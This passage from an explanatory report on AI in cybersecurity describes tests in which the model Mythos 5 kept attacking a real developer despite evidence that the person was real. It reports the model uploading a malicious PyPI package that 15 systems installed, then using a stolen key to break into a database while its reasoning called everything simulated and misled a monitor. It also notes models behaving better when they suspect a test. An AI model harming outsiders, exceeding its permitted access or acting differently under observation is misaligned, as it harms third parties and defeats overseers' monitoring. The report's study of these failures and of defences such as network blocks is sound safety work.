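AISI says its settings do not reflect how the public can use these models. However, one of those settings, the absence of safety filters, is available to some organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the filters in its public model, Fable 5.

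### The replays

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas", which suggested that it took them for part of the exercise. To test whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the run just before the model submitted the malicious change (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, along with up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

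Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When asked directly, it said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, even with only about four additions. A mistaken belief about the maintainer is therefore a poor explanation for its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue the task. For example, it took a CLAUDE.md file in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers use such files.

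An explicit ban worked far better than information alone. When the summary also told the model not to attack, it continued attacking in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still a high failure rate for an explicit ban, although one in the user's own instructions might work better than one in a summary.

Anthropic replayed the same run for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% after researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, evidence that the developers were real made little difference. The model stopped in 5% of replays with that evidence and in 2% without it.

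Anthropic suggests that an attack builds a kind of momentum. AISI's result fits this, because its replay started late. But Anthropic's early edits changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI's edits changed the facts in a summary, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference in their results.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

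The low rates are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra may instead have behaved worse than it would in a real network, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results it received were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, by its own account, rather than because of harm or the rules.

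In a different test, Mythos 5 did affect real systems. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it. It then used a key from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning described everything as simulated, and Anthropic found that a monitor reading this reasoning after the event would have been misled. A monitor that blocked dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour.

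A project's maintainers can treat such a contribution like any other from a stranger, because a malicious change is equally harmful whether a person or an agent wrote it. The agent's operator has better options, such as blocking network access. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A network block works even if the model misidentifies its surroundings.

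### What the reports miss

AI providers can see misuse only on their own services. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any provider, and one who divides the work between two services shows each company only part of it. We therefore learn more from the published cases about attackers who used commercial models and were caught than about attackers in general. Publishing a report of misuse can also be good publicity for a company, since it can make the model look powerful and the company look vigilant.

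Investigators with only the malware have difficulty telling whether a model wrote it. Long explanatory comments may suggest that one did, but an attacker can delete them, and some people write that way. Even proof that a model wrote the code would be weak evidence of who planned the attack, because so many programmers now use AI. The hackerbot-claw account's claim to be an autonomous agent remains unproven for similar reasons. Stronger evidence comes from conversation records, or from a program that contains its own requests to a model, as in the Nx case.

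The AISI test is unusually well documented because the institute had a record of every step the agents took, including their reasoning. But it was a hacking exercise with open internet access, so we cannot infer from it how often agents attack strangers during ordinary programming. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

### Finding and fixing flaws

Defenders use the same abilities. In August 2025, DARPA, a US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Anthropic's invitation programme for Mythos 5 has a similar purpose.

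Developers have some advantages over attackers because they can search their code before anyone else sees it and they know what it is supposed to do. They could also ask an agent to attack its own code before release. Wu and colleagues gave the agents they tested no instructions about security, so the poor results do not show how many flaws the agents would find if asked to look.

After a flaw is discovered, someone still has to confirm it, check the repair and persuade users to install it, while an attacker may need only one flaw in software that somebody has not updated. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how much the quality of bug reports matters. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that false security reports written with AI were wasting the project's time. Later that year, a researcher who used AI analysis tools sent the project a list of suspected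 errors that led to about 50 corrections.
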